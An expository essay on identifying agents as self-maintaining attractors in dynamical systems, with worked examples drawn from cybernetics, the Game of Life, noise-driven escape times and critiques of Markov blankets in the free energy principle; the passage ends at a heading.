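# Identifying Agents as Self-Maintaining Attractors in Dynamical Systems

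## The proposal and the mathematics it needs

Philosophers and researchers in artificial life commonly use the word "agent" for a thing that acts on its surroundings, perceives them and pursues goals. The usual examples are people, animals and bacteria. Most theories of agents assume that the agent has already been identified and describe how it interacts with its environment. A smaller body of work is about how to find the agents, if there are any, in a whole world, given the rules by which that world changes. The world is often a simulation small enough to write down completely.

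The rules are not defined in terms of agents. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) points out that the same physical laws hold in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not, yet the two volumes plainly differ. He studies what this difference consists in using small formal universes such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule, the same at every cell. He wants an account that is compatible with uniform laws, and in a universe that small nobody can introduce an agent just by imagining one.

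One proposal is that an agent is a stable pattern that keeps itself going. A bacterium fits this description because it persists as its molecules come and go, recovers from small injuries, and makes the enzymes and membrane that its own chemistry needs. A pebble may last a million years longer, but it does nothing to maintain itself. If the proposal is even roughly right, investigators can look for agents using the existing theory of dynamical systems, which studies how states change under fixed rules and where they end up. This search will also find other things. For example, Biehl's criterion for identifying entities, which requires every part of a pattern to make the other parts more probable, also admits soap bubbles.

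The idea comes from two older fields. In cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, equated adaptive behaviour with the behaviour of a stable system, one that keeps its "essential variables", such as blood pressure, within the limits of survival. In theoretical biology, Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, described living things as autopoietic, or continually producing their own components. Stafford Beer's preface to that book connects the two by describing an autopoietic system as a homeostat, a device that keeps a critical variable within limits, where that variable is the system's own organisation. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe had already simulated a minimal case on a computer in *Autopoiesis* (1974). The idea entered agent foundations, the search for a mathematical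 account of what an agent is, through Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which treats optimization as the movement of a whole system towards a small set of target states despite disturbances.

### States, trajectories and a ball in a bowl

The state space, X, is the set of all conditions a system can be in, each condition being one point. If n numbers describe the system, a state is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The rule of change is often a differential equation,

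dx/dt = f(x),

where f gives the speed and direction of change at every state. This form assumes that the rule never changes and that the present state alone fixes the future. In a world that moves in steps, like the Game of Life, a map Φ does the same job: x(t+1) = Φ(x(t)).

We write φₜ(x₀) for the state a system reaches at time t if it starts at x₀. The trajectory from x₀ is the path of states {φₜ(x₀) : t ≥ 0}. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) gives full definitions of this and most of the terms below.

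Ashby's illustration is a ball that rolls on a corrugated surface, with so much friction that its momentum hardly matters. Take a single trough with its bottom at position 3 and the profile of a parabola. Under heavy friction the slope beneath the ball sets its speed (without friction it would set the acceleration), so the position y is the whole state. In suitable units,

dy/dt = −(y − 3), with the solution y(t) = 3 + (y₀ − 3)e⁻ᵗ.

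The distance to the bottom halves every 0.69 units of time. A ball that starts at 10 is at 5.58 after one unit and at 3.05 after five.

A fixed point is a state the system never leaves once there: f(x\*) = 0. The ball has exactly one, y = 3.

A cycle is a trajectory that returns to its starting state and repeats, so φ_τ(x₀) = x₀ for some τ > 0, where x₀ is not a fixed point. The smallest such τ is the period. The ball in the bowl cannot cycle, because to come back along a line it would have to pass some position in both directions, and the rule allows only one direction at each position. Ashby's example of a cycle is a thermostat that settles into a small, steady oscillation. A satellite in an ideal orbit also follows a cycle, but a nudge moves it to a new orbit, where it stays. Proverbio and colleagues use "limit cycle" only for a cycle that has no other cycles close by and that at least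 one outside trajectory approaches. *The ground of optimization* mistakenly lists the satellite as a limit cycle, although Flint notes earlier in the essay that a disturbed satellite has no tendency to return.

Fixed points and cycles are both invariant sets. An invariant set is a set A that the dynamics maps onto itself: φₜ(A) = A for all t ≥ 0. A forward-invariant set satisfies only φₜ(A) ⊆ A, so that trajectories which start inside never leave. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems*, separate the two, and the ball shows why it's worth the trouble. No ball that starts between 2 and 4 ever leaves that interval, so the interval is forward-invariant. It is not invariant, because after one unit of time all those balls lie between 2.63 and 3.37, and the range goes on shrinking towards the single point 3. (Ashby calls a region's field "stable"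 when no trajectory from inside leaves the region, which is forward invariance under another name.)

### A chemical that makes itself

The second system is a well-stirred tank that holds a chemical at concentration x, where x cannot be negative. The chemical's molecules help to make more of the same:

dx/dt = 4x² − 3x − x³.

The first term is production. Two molecules must meet to turn raw material, which is always abundant, into a third. Production therefore grows as x² under mass-action kinetics, the standard assumption that a reaction's rate is proportional to the product of its reactants' concentrations. The second term is decay, in which each molecule breaks down on its own, at the same rate however many others there are. The third is crowding, a loss that takes three molecules at once, so it hardly matters when the chemical is scarce and dominates when the chemical is plentiful. The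 coefficients 4, 3 and 1 make the answers whole numbers and have no chemical meaning.

The right-hand side factorises as −x(x − 1)(x − 3), so the fixed points are 0, 1 and 3. At any other value of x, its sign shows whether x increases or decreases, and therefore which fixed point x approaches.

| Starting concentration | Rate of change at a sample point | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | −0.625 at x = 0.5 | Falls towards 0 |
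| Between 1 and 3 | +2 at x = 2 | Rises towards 3 |
| Above 3 | −12 at x = 4 | Falls towards 3 |

Calculus gives a quicker test for stability near a fixed point. A small displacement u from x\* obeys du/dt ≈ f′(x\*)u, so it decays if f′(x\*) is negative and grows if f′(x\*) is positive. Here f′(x) = 8x − 3 − 3x², which is −3 at 0, +2 at 1 and −6 at 3, so 0 and 3 are stable and 1 is unstable. With several variables, the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) replaces f′, and a fixed point is stable and draws in nearby states if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. The test shows that 3 draws in nearby states, but finding how far away those states can be requires something like the table.

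### Attractors, basins and boundaries

An attractor is an invariant set that all nearby trajectories approach. In symbols, A is invariant, and some neighbourhood W of A exists such that

dist(φₜ(x₀), A) → 0 as t → ∞, for every x₀ in W,

where dist is the distance from a state to the nearest point of A. A careful definition adds that trajectories which start close enough to A also stay close on the way. The ball has one attractor, y = 3. The chemical has two fixed points that qualify, 0 and 3.

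Authors define "attractor" differently, and whether the unstable state x = 1 counts as one depends on the definition. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2018), in *An information-theoretic approach to self-organisation*, define an attractor as a set that trajectories never leave and that contains no smaller set of the same kind. By that definition 1 is an attractor, although every neighbouring state moves away from it. Proverbio and colleagues' formal definition requires a stable invariant set with at least one starting state that converges to it. The stability requirement rules out 1, but the convergence requirement excludes nothing, since the set's own members always converge to it. A ball on a flat table would therefore have an attractor at every position. Their separate notion of asymptotic stability excludes such cases by requiring a whole neighbourhood to converge. Ortega and Rossmannek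 use "global attractor" for whatever remains of the state space after the rule has acted on it indefinitely, ⋂ₙ Φⁿ(X). For the tank that is the entire interval from 0 to 3, which includes both stable states and the unstable one.

The interval from 0 to 3 counts as an attractor even under the definition with the neighbourhood W, because it is invariant and everything outside it moves towards it. An investigator looking for individual patterns wants the smallest attractors, so the clause about smaller sets in Rosas and colleagues' definition is worth keeping for that purpose.

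The basin of attraction of A is the set of all starting states whose trajectories approach A:

B(A) = {x₀ : dist(φₜ(x₀), A) → 0 as t → ∞}.

The ball's basin is the whole line because its equation, unlike a real bowl, has no rim. For the chemical, the basin of 3 is every x above 1, and the basin of 0 is every x from 0 up to but not including 1.

A state is on the boundary between basins if points from different basins lie arbitrarily close to it. The boundary of a single basin B(A), written ∂B(A), is the closure of B(A) minus its interior. In the tank, the boundary is the single state x = 1. With two variables it is typically a curve, and with three a surface. A trajectory that starts exactly on the boundary stays on it, but no real tank could be held there. From 1.01 the concentration rises to 3, and from 0.99 it falls to 0. A displacement of 0.01 takes more than one unit of time to grow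 to 0.1, so someone who watches only briefly could mistake the unstable state for a stable one.

### Staying, attracting and self-maintaining

Invariance means that a system in the set stays in the set. Attraction means that a system near the set moves towards it. A pattern is self-maintaining if its own processes produce the conditions those processes need to continue. The examples so far are enough to distinguish these three properties.

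| State | Invariant | Attracts its neighbours | Replaces its own losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a flat table, any position | Yes | No | No |
| Ball in the bowl, y = 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical, x = 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical, x = 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical, x = 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At x = 3 the amount in the tank is as steady as the ball at the bottom of its bowl, but the tank is still producing 36 units per unit of time and losing the same amount, 9 to decay and 27 to crowding. Since the tank holds only 3 units, the average molecule lasts a twelfth of a unit of time. Ashby points out that "resting" describes the variables and not the machine. A muscle at constant tension, for example, is still metabolising.

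The difference appears when the relevant process is switched off. The ball stays where it is if the bowl is flattened, but if production in the tank stops, the equation becomes dx/dt = −3x − x³ and the concentration falls towards 0. It drops from 3 to 1 in (ln 3)/6, or about 0.18, units of time. After a longer interruption, the concentration is in the basin of 0, so it continues towards 0 even if production resumes.

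An investigator could not read all this off the trajectories, as a third system shows. A ball rolls under heavy friction on a track of height x⁴/4 − 4x³/3 + 3x²/2, which has dips at 0 and 3 and a ridge at 1. The ball obeys exactly the same equation as the chemical, so it has the same fixed points, attractors and basins, but the ball produces nothing. The function f is therefore not enough to settle whether a pattern maintains itself. That depends on how f breaks down into processes, and on which of them build the pattern up and which wear it away. "Given only the rules" has to mean rules detailed enough to show the processes separately.

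The two remaining rows for the chemical bear on a later claim of Ashby's. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes him as holding that every isolated, determinate system under unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. He argues that systems go to equilibrium and that most states are not equilibria, so a system approaching equilibrium moves from many states to few and in that sense selects. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, objects that some systems never settle, since chaotic systems without friction can wander over nearly all of their state space forever. The tank suggests a second objection, which applies even to systems that do settle. Any start below 1 leads to an empty tank, which is selection in Ashby's sense. The empty state resists small disturbances very well but contains no organism. The state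 x = 1 has the opposite problem. It replaces its losses exactly, with 4 units made and 4 lost, but the slightest drop below 1 leads to an empty tank.

The chemical at 3 has all three properties but is still very different from a bacterium. The tank walls contain it, and something else supplies its raw material. It lacks a self-made boundary, which autopoiesis in the full sense requires.

### The questions in order

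Going from a rule of change to a claim about an agent requires answering seven questions in order, because each depends on the answers before it.

1. Which states? The investigator has to choose the quantities that make up a state, and to decide which of the resulting states count as the same agent. Ashby's example is a square card balanced on one edge, which is stable against a push along the edge and unstable against a push at right angles to it. The verdict depends on which displacement the chosen variables record.

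2. Which boundary? Some variables belong to the candidate and the rest to its surroundings. In the stirred tank a single number describes everything, so the question cannot even arise there. For a bacterium the membrane is an obvious place to start.

3. Does it attract? This means finding the attractor, measuring its basin and checking that the system comes back after a disturbance.

4. Does it maintain itself? Here the investigator needs the separate processes, as the ball on the two-dip track shows.

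5. Where does it die? The basin boundary is part of the answer but may not be all of it. A tank at 0.9 still contains the chemical, although without outside help the chemical will disappear.

6. How does it respond? Two patterns may survive the same disturbances and recover from them by quite different routes.

7. Does it have a goal? A pendulum returns to the centre from either side, and Ashby was content to call the behaviour of any such stable system "goal-seeking". Many people would want more than a reliable return before they credited a pendulum with a goal.

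## Choosing the state space and deciding what counts as the same agent

The ball in the bowl has an attractor at y = 3 only because its equation leaves out nearly everything about the ball and the bowl. Friction warms them both, and that heat is motion of their atoms. If an investigator isolated the ball and bowl and recorded the position and momentum of every atom, that fuller description would have no attractor. So before looking for attractors, the investigator has to decide what to record, how finely, for how long, and which of the recorded states to treat as the same.

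### Isolated systems have no attractors

Classical mechanics gives the state of an isolated system as a list of positions q₁, …, qₙ and momenta p₁, …, pₙ. The system's energy, as a function H(q, p), fixes how they change:

dqᵢ/dt = ∂H/∂pᵢ, dpᵢ/dt = −∂H/∂qᵢ.

Liouville's theorem states that if every state in a region of this state space evolves for the same length of time, the region's volume stays the same, though the region may stretch into a thread or fold over itself. The proof in *Liouville's Theorem*, a section of a mechanics textbook, starts from any rule dx/dt = f(x) and shows that a region's volume changes at a rate equal to the integral of Σ ∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ over the region. Under the equations above, the terms of the sum cancel in pairs, because ∂²H/∂q∂p appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

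An attractor needs a neighbourhood of states that all converge on it. This is impossible if the dynamics preserve volume and the available states fill only a finite volume, as they do for atoms in a sealed box with limited energy. Let U be a small region near the supposed attractor but not touching it, and let its image at each hour be the set of states that U has evolved into by then. Every image has the same volume as U, so infinitely many of them cannot fit into a finite space without overlapping. If the images at hours 4 and 9 overlap, for example, then running both back four hours shows that the image at hour 5 overlaps U, so some states that started in U have returned to it.

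Poincaré's recurrence theorem further implies that almost every state repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it began. A state that keeps returning to U is not settling on the attractor. The whole state space still meets the definition of an attractor, but this doesn't help identify an agent. The textbook's example is a gas that starts in one corner of a perfectly sealed room and returns to that corner after an extremely long time.

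The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a frictionless pendulum with exactly enough energy to keep approaching the upright position without reaching it. The pendulum never returns to its starting state, but such states together have zero volume, so they cannot fill a neighbourhood.

The textbook also treats a damped spring, which has an attractor in one choice of variables but not in another. With mass 5, damping 3 and stiffness 1/4, the position x obeys 5x″ + 3x′ + x/4 = 0, and every motion dies away. In the plane of position and velocity, the area of any patch of states shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.6t), to 0.25% of its original size after ten units of time, and the state of rest is an attractor. The same motions also obey Hamilton's equations with a time-dependent energy function if the momentum is defined as p = 5e^(0.6t)x′. In the plane of x and p, areas stay constant because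 p grows without limit as x shrinks, so there is no attractor.

### How ignoring details lets attractors in

A coarse-graining groups a system's detailed states, or microstates, into classes called macrostates, and the investigator tracks only the macrostate. Many macrostates can lead to the same macrostate even when no two microstates ever evolve into the same microstate.

In a toy world, a hundred cells in a ring each hold a 0 or a 1, and every step moves all the contents one place clockwise. The rule is reversible because moving the contents back one place recovers the previous state. Cell 1 is the system, and the other 99 cells are its surroundings, which all start at 0. Whatever cell 1 held at first, it holds 0 after one step. If somebody flips it to 1, it returns to 0 a step later. For 99 steps, an observer of cell 1 alone sees an attractor at 0. The two possible starting states, with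 cell 1 at 0 or 1, remain distinct in the full ring because the old content of cell 1 has moved to another cell, and it returns at step 100. Resetting cell 1 after each flip also replaces a 0 in the surroundings with a 1.

Daniel C concludes in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that an agent can steer a subsystem from many states to few only if the variety goes somewhere else. The agent can release the variety into the environment as heat, take it into its own memory by measuring the subsystem, or cancel it using information it already has. The standard example of measurement is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper that lets gas molecules through to the right side of a room and not back. A molecule on the right may have started there or come through the door. Because the laws are reversible, the two histories must still leave different states behind, and the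 difference is in the demon's memory. A system that includes the demon therefore still obeys Liouville's theorem. *The Simplest Exorcism of Maxwell's Demon* argues that a demon that reliably drove a gas far from equilibrium would compress the joint states of gas and demon, which the theorem rules out.

This is a problem for Flint's definition. *The ground of optimization* requires an optimizing system to be "physically closed", with the thing that optimizes and the thing it optimizes both inside. One of the essay's examples is a building crew in a sealed chamber with food, power and materials. Let B be the basin and T the target set. If every state in B has reached T by time t, then φₜ(B) lies inside T, and so

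volume(T) ≥ volume(φₜ(B)) = volume(B).

Flint wants T to be much smaller than B. If size means volume in the full state space, no isolated system qualifies. (In thermodynamics a "closed" system may still exchange heat, which would remove the conflict, but Flint's sealed chambers are meant to run down like isolated ones.)

Flint acknowledges that any sealed chamber eventually fills with uniform gas, and the essay suggests either assuming an external power source or considering behaviour only up to some time T. The time limit deals with the eventual decay but not with the inequality, which holds over any length of time. The power source is closer to what is needed, but the system also needs a sink for entropy, as Thomas Kwa points out in a comment on *The ground of optimization*. He suggests that a system which narrows its possibilities by X bits has to send at least X bits to the sink. A system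 that goes from 1,024 equally likely arrangements to one would therefore have to send at least ten bits there.

The better reply is that targets are sets of coarse-grained states. "The house is finished" describes an enormous set of atomic arrangements, which includes every way the crew's heat and breath might have spread through the chamber. By the inequality, that set is at least as large as the set of starting microstates, but the number of ways the bricks are arranged has shrunk. So the definition still works if size is a count of macrostates, and the investigator picks the macrostates. Flint refuses to call the universe an optimizing system because its target, maximum entropy, fills nearly the whole basin. That is true when size is measured in microstates, and by that measure the sealed building site would fail too.

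### A pattern that moves

This problem with volume does not arise in John Conway's Game of Life, because its rule is not reversible. Each cell of an infinite square grid is live or dead and has eight neighbours, and all cells update together. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. A lone live cell or pair of live cells therefore vanishes at the next step, as Martin Gardner notes in *The Game of Life, Part I*. Many different grids lead to the empty one, so Life can have attractors even when the investigator records every cell.

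The difficulty with Life is motion. The glider is a pattern of five live cells:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

At step 4 the glider has its original shape, one cell further right and one further down. If S shifts the whole grid by that amount, then Φ⁴(x) = S(x). On an infinite grid the exact state never recurs, so the glider is not a cycle unless the investigator disregards position. On an N by N grid whose opposite edges join, N of these shifts bring the glider back to its starting place, so the exact state recurs after 4N steps, provided the grid is large enough that the glider does not run into itself.

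| What counts as the same state | Steps until the glider recurs |
|---|---|
| The exact grid, infinite | Never |
| The exact grid, 100 by 100 with joined edges | 400 |
| Any shifted copy | 4 |
| Any shifted, rotated or reflected copy | 2 |

The last row is 2 because the shape at step 2 is a mirror image of the shape at step 0. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), Beer counts 16 glider configurations at each location: two forms, each left- or right-handed, in four orientations. The 100 by 100 grid therefore has 160,000 states with a lone glider, and they form 400 separate cycles of 400 states each. Treating states that differ only by a shift, rotation or reflection as the same leaves one cycle of two states.

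Mathematicians call this quotienting by a symmetry. A symmetry is an operation g that commutes with the rule, Φ(g(x)) = g(Φ(x)), and quotienting treats x and g(x) as a single point. The rule is still well defined after quotienting because equivalent states have equivalent successors. Shifting the entire grid is a symmetry, but moving a glider without moving a nearby obstacle is not, because the glider may hit the obstacle from one position and miss it from the other. An agent's position is therefore irrelevant only where its surroundings are the same everywhere.

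Quotienting also identifies a kind of pattern, not an individual. If one glider dies and another forms elsewhere, the list of shapes on the grid stays the same. Beer therefore counts a glider as the same one as a step earlier if it lies entirely within the region the earlier glider could have influenced, which in Life grows by one cell per step in each direction. This rule greatly changes his results on random grids. At the most favourable density of live cells, a random 100 by 100 grid contains about 1.2 gliders on average. Their surroundings destroy almost all of them in the first step, and nearly every glider present afterwards is new, so anyone who checked only for the presence of gliders would mistake the new ones for survivors.

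### Free directions

In a world with continuous symmetries, an attractor that ignores position is really a whole family of states. Two beads on a line, with a spring of natural length 1 between them and heavy friction, are enough to show this:

dx₁/dt = (x₂ − x₁) − 1, dx₂/dt = −[(x₂ − x₁) − 1].

The separation r = x₂ − x₁ obeys dr/dt = −2(r − 1) and returns to 1, while the midpoint moves only when something pushes the beads. If the right-hand bead is pushed 0.4 to the right, the pair recovers its length but stays 0.2 to the right of where it was. The set of all states with separation 1 is therefore an attractor, but no single resting state is. The Jacobian has eigenvalues −2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to shifting both beads together, a displacement that neither grows nor decays. A test that required every eigenvalue to be negative would reject this stable pair, unless the state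 recorded only r, which removes the zero eigenvalue.

In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) treat each moving pattern in Lenia, a version of Life with continuous cell values, as an attractor made up of a continuous family of states, with position and heading as free variables. They judge whether a disturbed pattern is still the same creature by a distance that ignores position and heading. But a pattern that recovers its shape with a different heading ends up somewhere else, so an investigator who quotients out heading to find the attractor still needs heading to describe what the pattern does. The rotational symmetry is also slightly imperfect, because on a grid of pixels a pattern's details depend on its angle to the axes.

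### Noise, and patterns that last only a long time

The track with two dips, at 0 and 3, and a ridge at 1 had two attractors. Now let random jolts of strength ε act on the ball:

dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2ε) dW,

where V(x) is the height of the track at x and W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continual random buffeting. There is no limit to how far a run of jolts can carry the ball, so sooner or later it crosses the ridge. Neither dip is an invariant set any more. In the long run, the share of time the ball spends near x is proportional to e^(−V(x)/ε), wherever it started.

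The useful question is then how long the ball stays. A set is metastable if the system settles into it much faster than it leaves. For a particle that starts in a dip at a and has to cross a ridge at z, the mean time to reach the other dip is approximately

E[τ] ≈ 2π / √(V″(a)·|V″(z)|) × e^([V(z) − V(a)]/ε).

*Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews this formula, which physicists used for decades before mathematicians fully proved it in 2004. For the dip at 3, the ridge is 8/3 higher than the dip, and the curvatures are 6 at the dip and −2 at the ridge. With ε = 0.1, the mean escape time is 1.81 × e^26.7, or about 690 billion units of time. The dip at 0 is only 5/12 deep, and the ball leaves it after about 165 units on average. Doubling ε to 0.2 reduces the mean escape time from the dip at 3 to about 1.1 million units.

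A ball displaced slightly from 3 gets most of the way back in half a unit of time. Over any time horizon between this settling time and the escape time, 3 behaves as an attractor. The T in Flint's "up to time T" should therefore be well above the settling time and well below the escape time. If no such T exists, there is no metastable set.

Escape times also vary widely from run to run. Berglund reports that for weak noise, the chance that a run lasts longer than s times the mean escape time approaches e^(−s), so about 37% of runs outlast the mean and about 10% end within the first tenth of it. A pattern that has already lasted a long time is no less likely to escape soon than a new one. An investigator who watches one pattern for a time t and sees no escape can be reasonably confident only that the mean is above t/3, because with a shorter mean the chance of seeing no escape would be below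 5%.

The formula assumes weak noise, heavy friction and motion that follows the slope of a landscape. Patterns sustained by a flow of energy or material generally have no such landscape. Wentzell and Freidlin's theory, which Berglund also covers, handles them by assigning every path φ an action, ½∫|dφ/dt − f(φ)|² dt, which is zero if the noiseless rule would have produced the path. If C is the lowest action of any path to the edge of the region, the mean escape time grows roughly as e^(C/2ε). When a single point on the edge can be reached with the lowest action, nearly all escapes under weak noise happen there, so the theory also gives the pattern's most likely way to die. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends the more exact formula to systems without a landscape, and *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin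 Process* (2025) extends it to particles with inertia.

None of these numbers apply to the self-making chemical, although it obeys the same noiseless equation as the ball. The chemical's noise comes from its molecules reacting one at a time, so an empty tank has no noise. Chance can take the tank from 3 to 0, but the tank then stays empty, so the self-maintaining state is long-lived but not permanent.

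Even in a deterministic world, the surroundings can have the same effect as noise. On Beer's random grids, gliders reach their greatest density after about 60 steps, and then collisions with debris reduce their number. By step 5,000 almost none remain, except in two narrow ranges of starting density. Whether gliders count as persistent in such a world therefore depends on the timescale.

### What to report, and how a bad choice shows

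A claim to have found an attractor means little unless it states the four choices behind it, each of which can go wrong in a way an investigator can check.

| Choice | Sign of a bad one |
|---|---|
| Variables | Two runs in the same recorded state go on to behave differently, depending on their history |
| Grain | The attractor vanishes when the cells or time steps become slightly finer or coarser |
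| Time horizon | Doubling the length of the run reverses the verdict |
| Equivalence of states | Two "equivalent" states respond differently to the same disturbance |

Including too many variables is as misleading as including too few. A commenter on *The ground of optimization* points out that adding dummy variables that reset to zero at every step enlarges the basin. Twenty binary dummies multiply the number of starting states by about a million but leave the target the same size, so a weak optimizing system looks powerful. The commenter suggests preferring the simplest state space, but concedes that simplicity will depend on the observer's assumptions. A partial check is to delete each variable in turn and see whether the others behave differently. In an isolated physical system, the resets would also show up in the entropy sink, because a variable can't be reset there without moving its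 old value somewhere else.

*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) proposes choosing macrostates by optimization. The investigator picks a measure of how good any map from detailed states to macrostates is, then looks for the map that scores best. The investigator still has to defend the measure, but it applies equally to every candidate map.

A pattern can survive longer at a coarser grain than at a finer one. Davis (2024), in *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*, gives an example from a variant of Lenia whose rule approximates a differential equation in small time steps. One of the variant's gliders lasts for 100 updates at a step size of 0.2. It disappears sooner at 0.26, and also at 0.17, where the approximation should be better. Because the glider depends on the stepwise rule, a report that gave only the equation would describe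 a system in which it cannot survive.

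## Drawing the boundary between agent and environment

An attractor is a set of states of the whole system. On the 100 by 100 grid with joined edges, each of the 400 states in a glider's cycle specifies all 10,000 cells, of which 9,995 are dead. The cycle does not distinguish the dead cells beside the glider, which the glider needs, from those on the far side of the grid. An investigator needs a further rule to say which part of the system is the agent. Researchers have proposed several rules, which require different inputs and can draw the boundary in different places.

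### Two coupled systems

The simplest rule is to decide in advance. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models an agent and its environment as two dynamical systems that drive each other. If x is the agent's state and y is the environment's, then

dx/dt = F(x; S(y)), dy/dt = G(y; M(x)),

where S picks out the features of the environment that affect the agent, and M the features of the agent that affect the environment. Each half is open, because the other half keeps changing its inputs. The two together are closed, and Beer holds their interaction responsible for the agent's behaviour.

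A small linear case shows how much the interaction can matter. Let u be the agent and v the environment, with

du/dt = u − 3v, dv/dt = u − 2v.

If v stays at 0, any displacement of u from 0 grows without limit. When u and v are coupled, both return to 0 from any starting state in a damped oscillation. Someone who studied the agent on its own would conclude that it had no stable state.

This scheme does not rule out any candidate agent, because any division of a system's variables into x and y gives equations of the required form. Twenty variables can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways, and the equations do not determine which group is the agent. Whether the groups are coupled can also depend on the choice of variables. The two beads joined by a spring are coupled if the variables are their positions, but if the variables are their separation and midpoint, neither variable affects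 the other.

Biehl's more basic objection is that an agent can't be a fixed set of variables. A glider moves from cell to cell, so it occupies different variables at different times. With a different starting grid, it might have been elsewhere or never have formed. Stipulating the boundary works for a robot, whose designer knows where the body ends, but in an unfamiliar world it assumes what we are trying to find.

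### Markov blankets

A second approach looks for the boundary in the statistics. Divide the variables into external ones e, internal ones i and a set b in between. The set b is a Markov blanket if

p(e, i | b) = p(e | b) p(i | b).

Once b is known, e gives no further information about i. Judea Pearl introduced the idea for networks of random variables without loops, where the connections determine the blanket. The blanket consists of the internal variables' direct causes, their direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

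The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets the basis of his free energy principle, a proposed general theory of things that persist. He divides the blanket into sensory variables s and active variables a. External and internal variables affect each other only through the blanket. The standard example of a blanket is a cell's membrane.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that the literature on the principle had used two different definitions of a blanket. One concerns the wiring: no direct influence runs between e and i, none from i to s, and none from e to a. The other concerns the steady state, the probability distribution p\* that the noisy system settles into, and requires e and i to be independent under p\* once s and a are known. Neither implies the other. Their counterexample has four variables, each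 with its own independent noise of unit strength:

de/dt = −e − ⅔(s + a) + noise
ds/dt = −s − ⅔(e + a) + noise
da/dt = −a − ⅔(s + i) + noise
di/dt = −i − ⅔(s + a) + noise

The equations have the right wiring, since i is missing from the first two and e from the last two. The steady state is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In a Gaussian, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse of the covariance matrix is zero. Here the entry for e and i is −12/85. Their diagonal entries are both 236/255, so dividing by that value and reversing the sign gives a correlation of 0.15 between e and i with s and a held fixed. The correlation remains because e and i have both been responding to earlier values of s and a, which can't be recovered from the present values.

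The second counterexample is the reverse, with a blanket in the steady state but not in the wiring. The couplings are −½, and weak direct links of about −0.08 connect the two sides, so the dependences cancel exactly. An investigator who looked only at snapshots would miss the direct links.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues worked out when the right wiring produces a blanket in the steady state of a linear system. If the noise is equal and every influence is symmetric, so that e affects s exactly as strongly as s affects e, the inverse covariance matrix is proportional to the wiring matrix, and a missing link guarantees a zero. Without that symmetry, blankets appear only for special combinations of parameters or special layouts. The researchers consider this a serious restriction because living things depend on asymmetric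 exchanges with their surroundings. A 2022 follow-up, *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, examines the question in two standard nonequilibrium models.

The failure can be slight, however. If every coupling in the four-variable example is 0.1 instead of −⅔, the leftover correlation falls to about 0.005, which would take over 100,000 independent snapshots to detect. An approximate blanket is therefore a reasonable description of weakly coupled systems, as Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge.

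### From a steady state to inference

Friston also claims that the states inside the blanket appear to infer the external states. If this were right, finding a boundary would be a large step towards finding an agent, because whatever was inside would already have something like beliefs.

The argument starts by rewriting the rule of change in terms of the steady state:

f = (Γ + R) ∇ ln p\*.

Here Γ describes the strength of the noise, and its term pushes the system towards more probable states. R describes circulation among equally probable states. The next step introduces a distribution q(e | i), a "belief" about the external variables that depends on the internal ones, and defines the free energy

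F = −ln p\*(s, a, i) + KL[q(e | i) ‖ p\*(e | s, a, i)].

The first term measures how improbable, or surprising, the present state is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the correct conditional distribution. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two agree. Friston originally argued that the internal and active variables move so as to reduce F, and that the belief must therefore match the correct distribution.

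Biehl and colleagues show that this does not follow. The motion of the internal variables could already be written using the first term alone, so the version with F describes the same motion only if the second term contributes nothing. If noise acts on all these variables, this means that the second term does not change when i or a changes, so nothing i does can bring it to a minimum. They also construct examples in which it is arbitrarily large. In other systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket, no suitable q exists.

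Later versions of the principle replace i with the most likely internal state given the blanket. This avoids the counterexamples, but the most likely state is a function of s and a, so Biehl and colleagues question whether the belief belongs to the internal variables or to the blanket. They add that their results do not affect models that assume an agent which minimises free energy. Those models do not help find agents, because they assume one from the start.

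Aguilera and colleagues object to a different step, which treats the average rate of change of the external variables as the rate of change of the best guess about them. The two rates differ even in a system with one external variable, e, and one blanket variable, b. Suppose de/dt = −e + noise and db/dt = −b + e + noise, with both noises of unit strength. In the steady state, the best guess of e is b/3. When b is 3, the guess is 1 and e is falling at an average rate of 1, but the guess is falling at an average rate of only ⅔. The noise in b also makes the guess fluctuate. In Aguilera and colleagues' simulations, with couplings of magnitude 0.1, a variable that followed the average rate wandered at random and soon diverged from the actual best guess.

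### What the defenders reply

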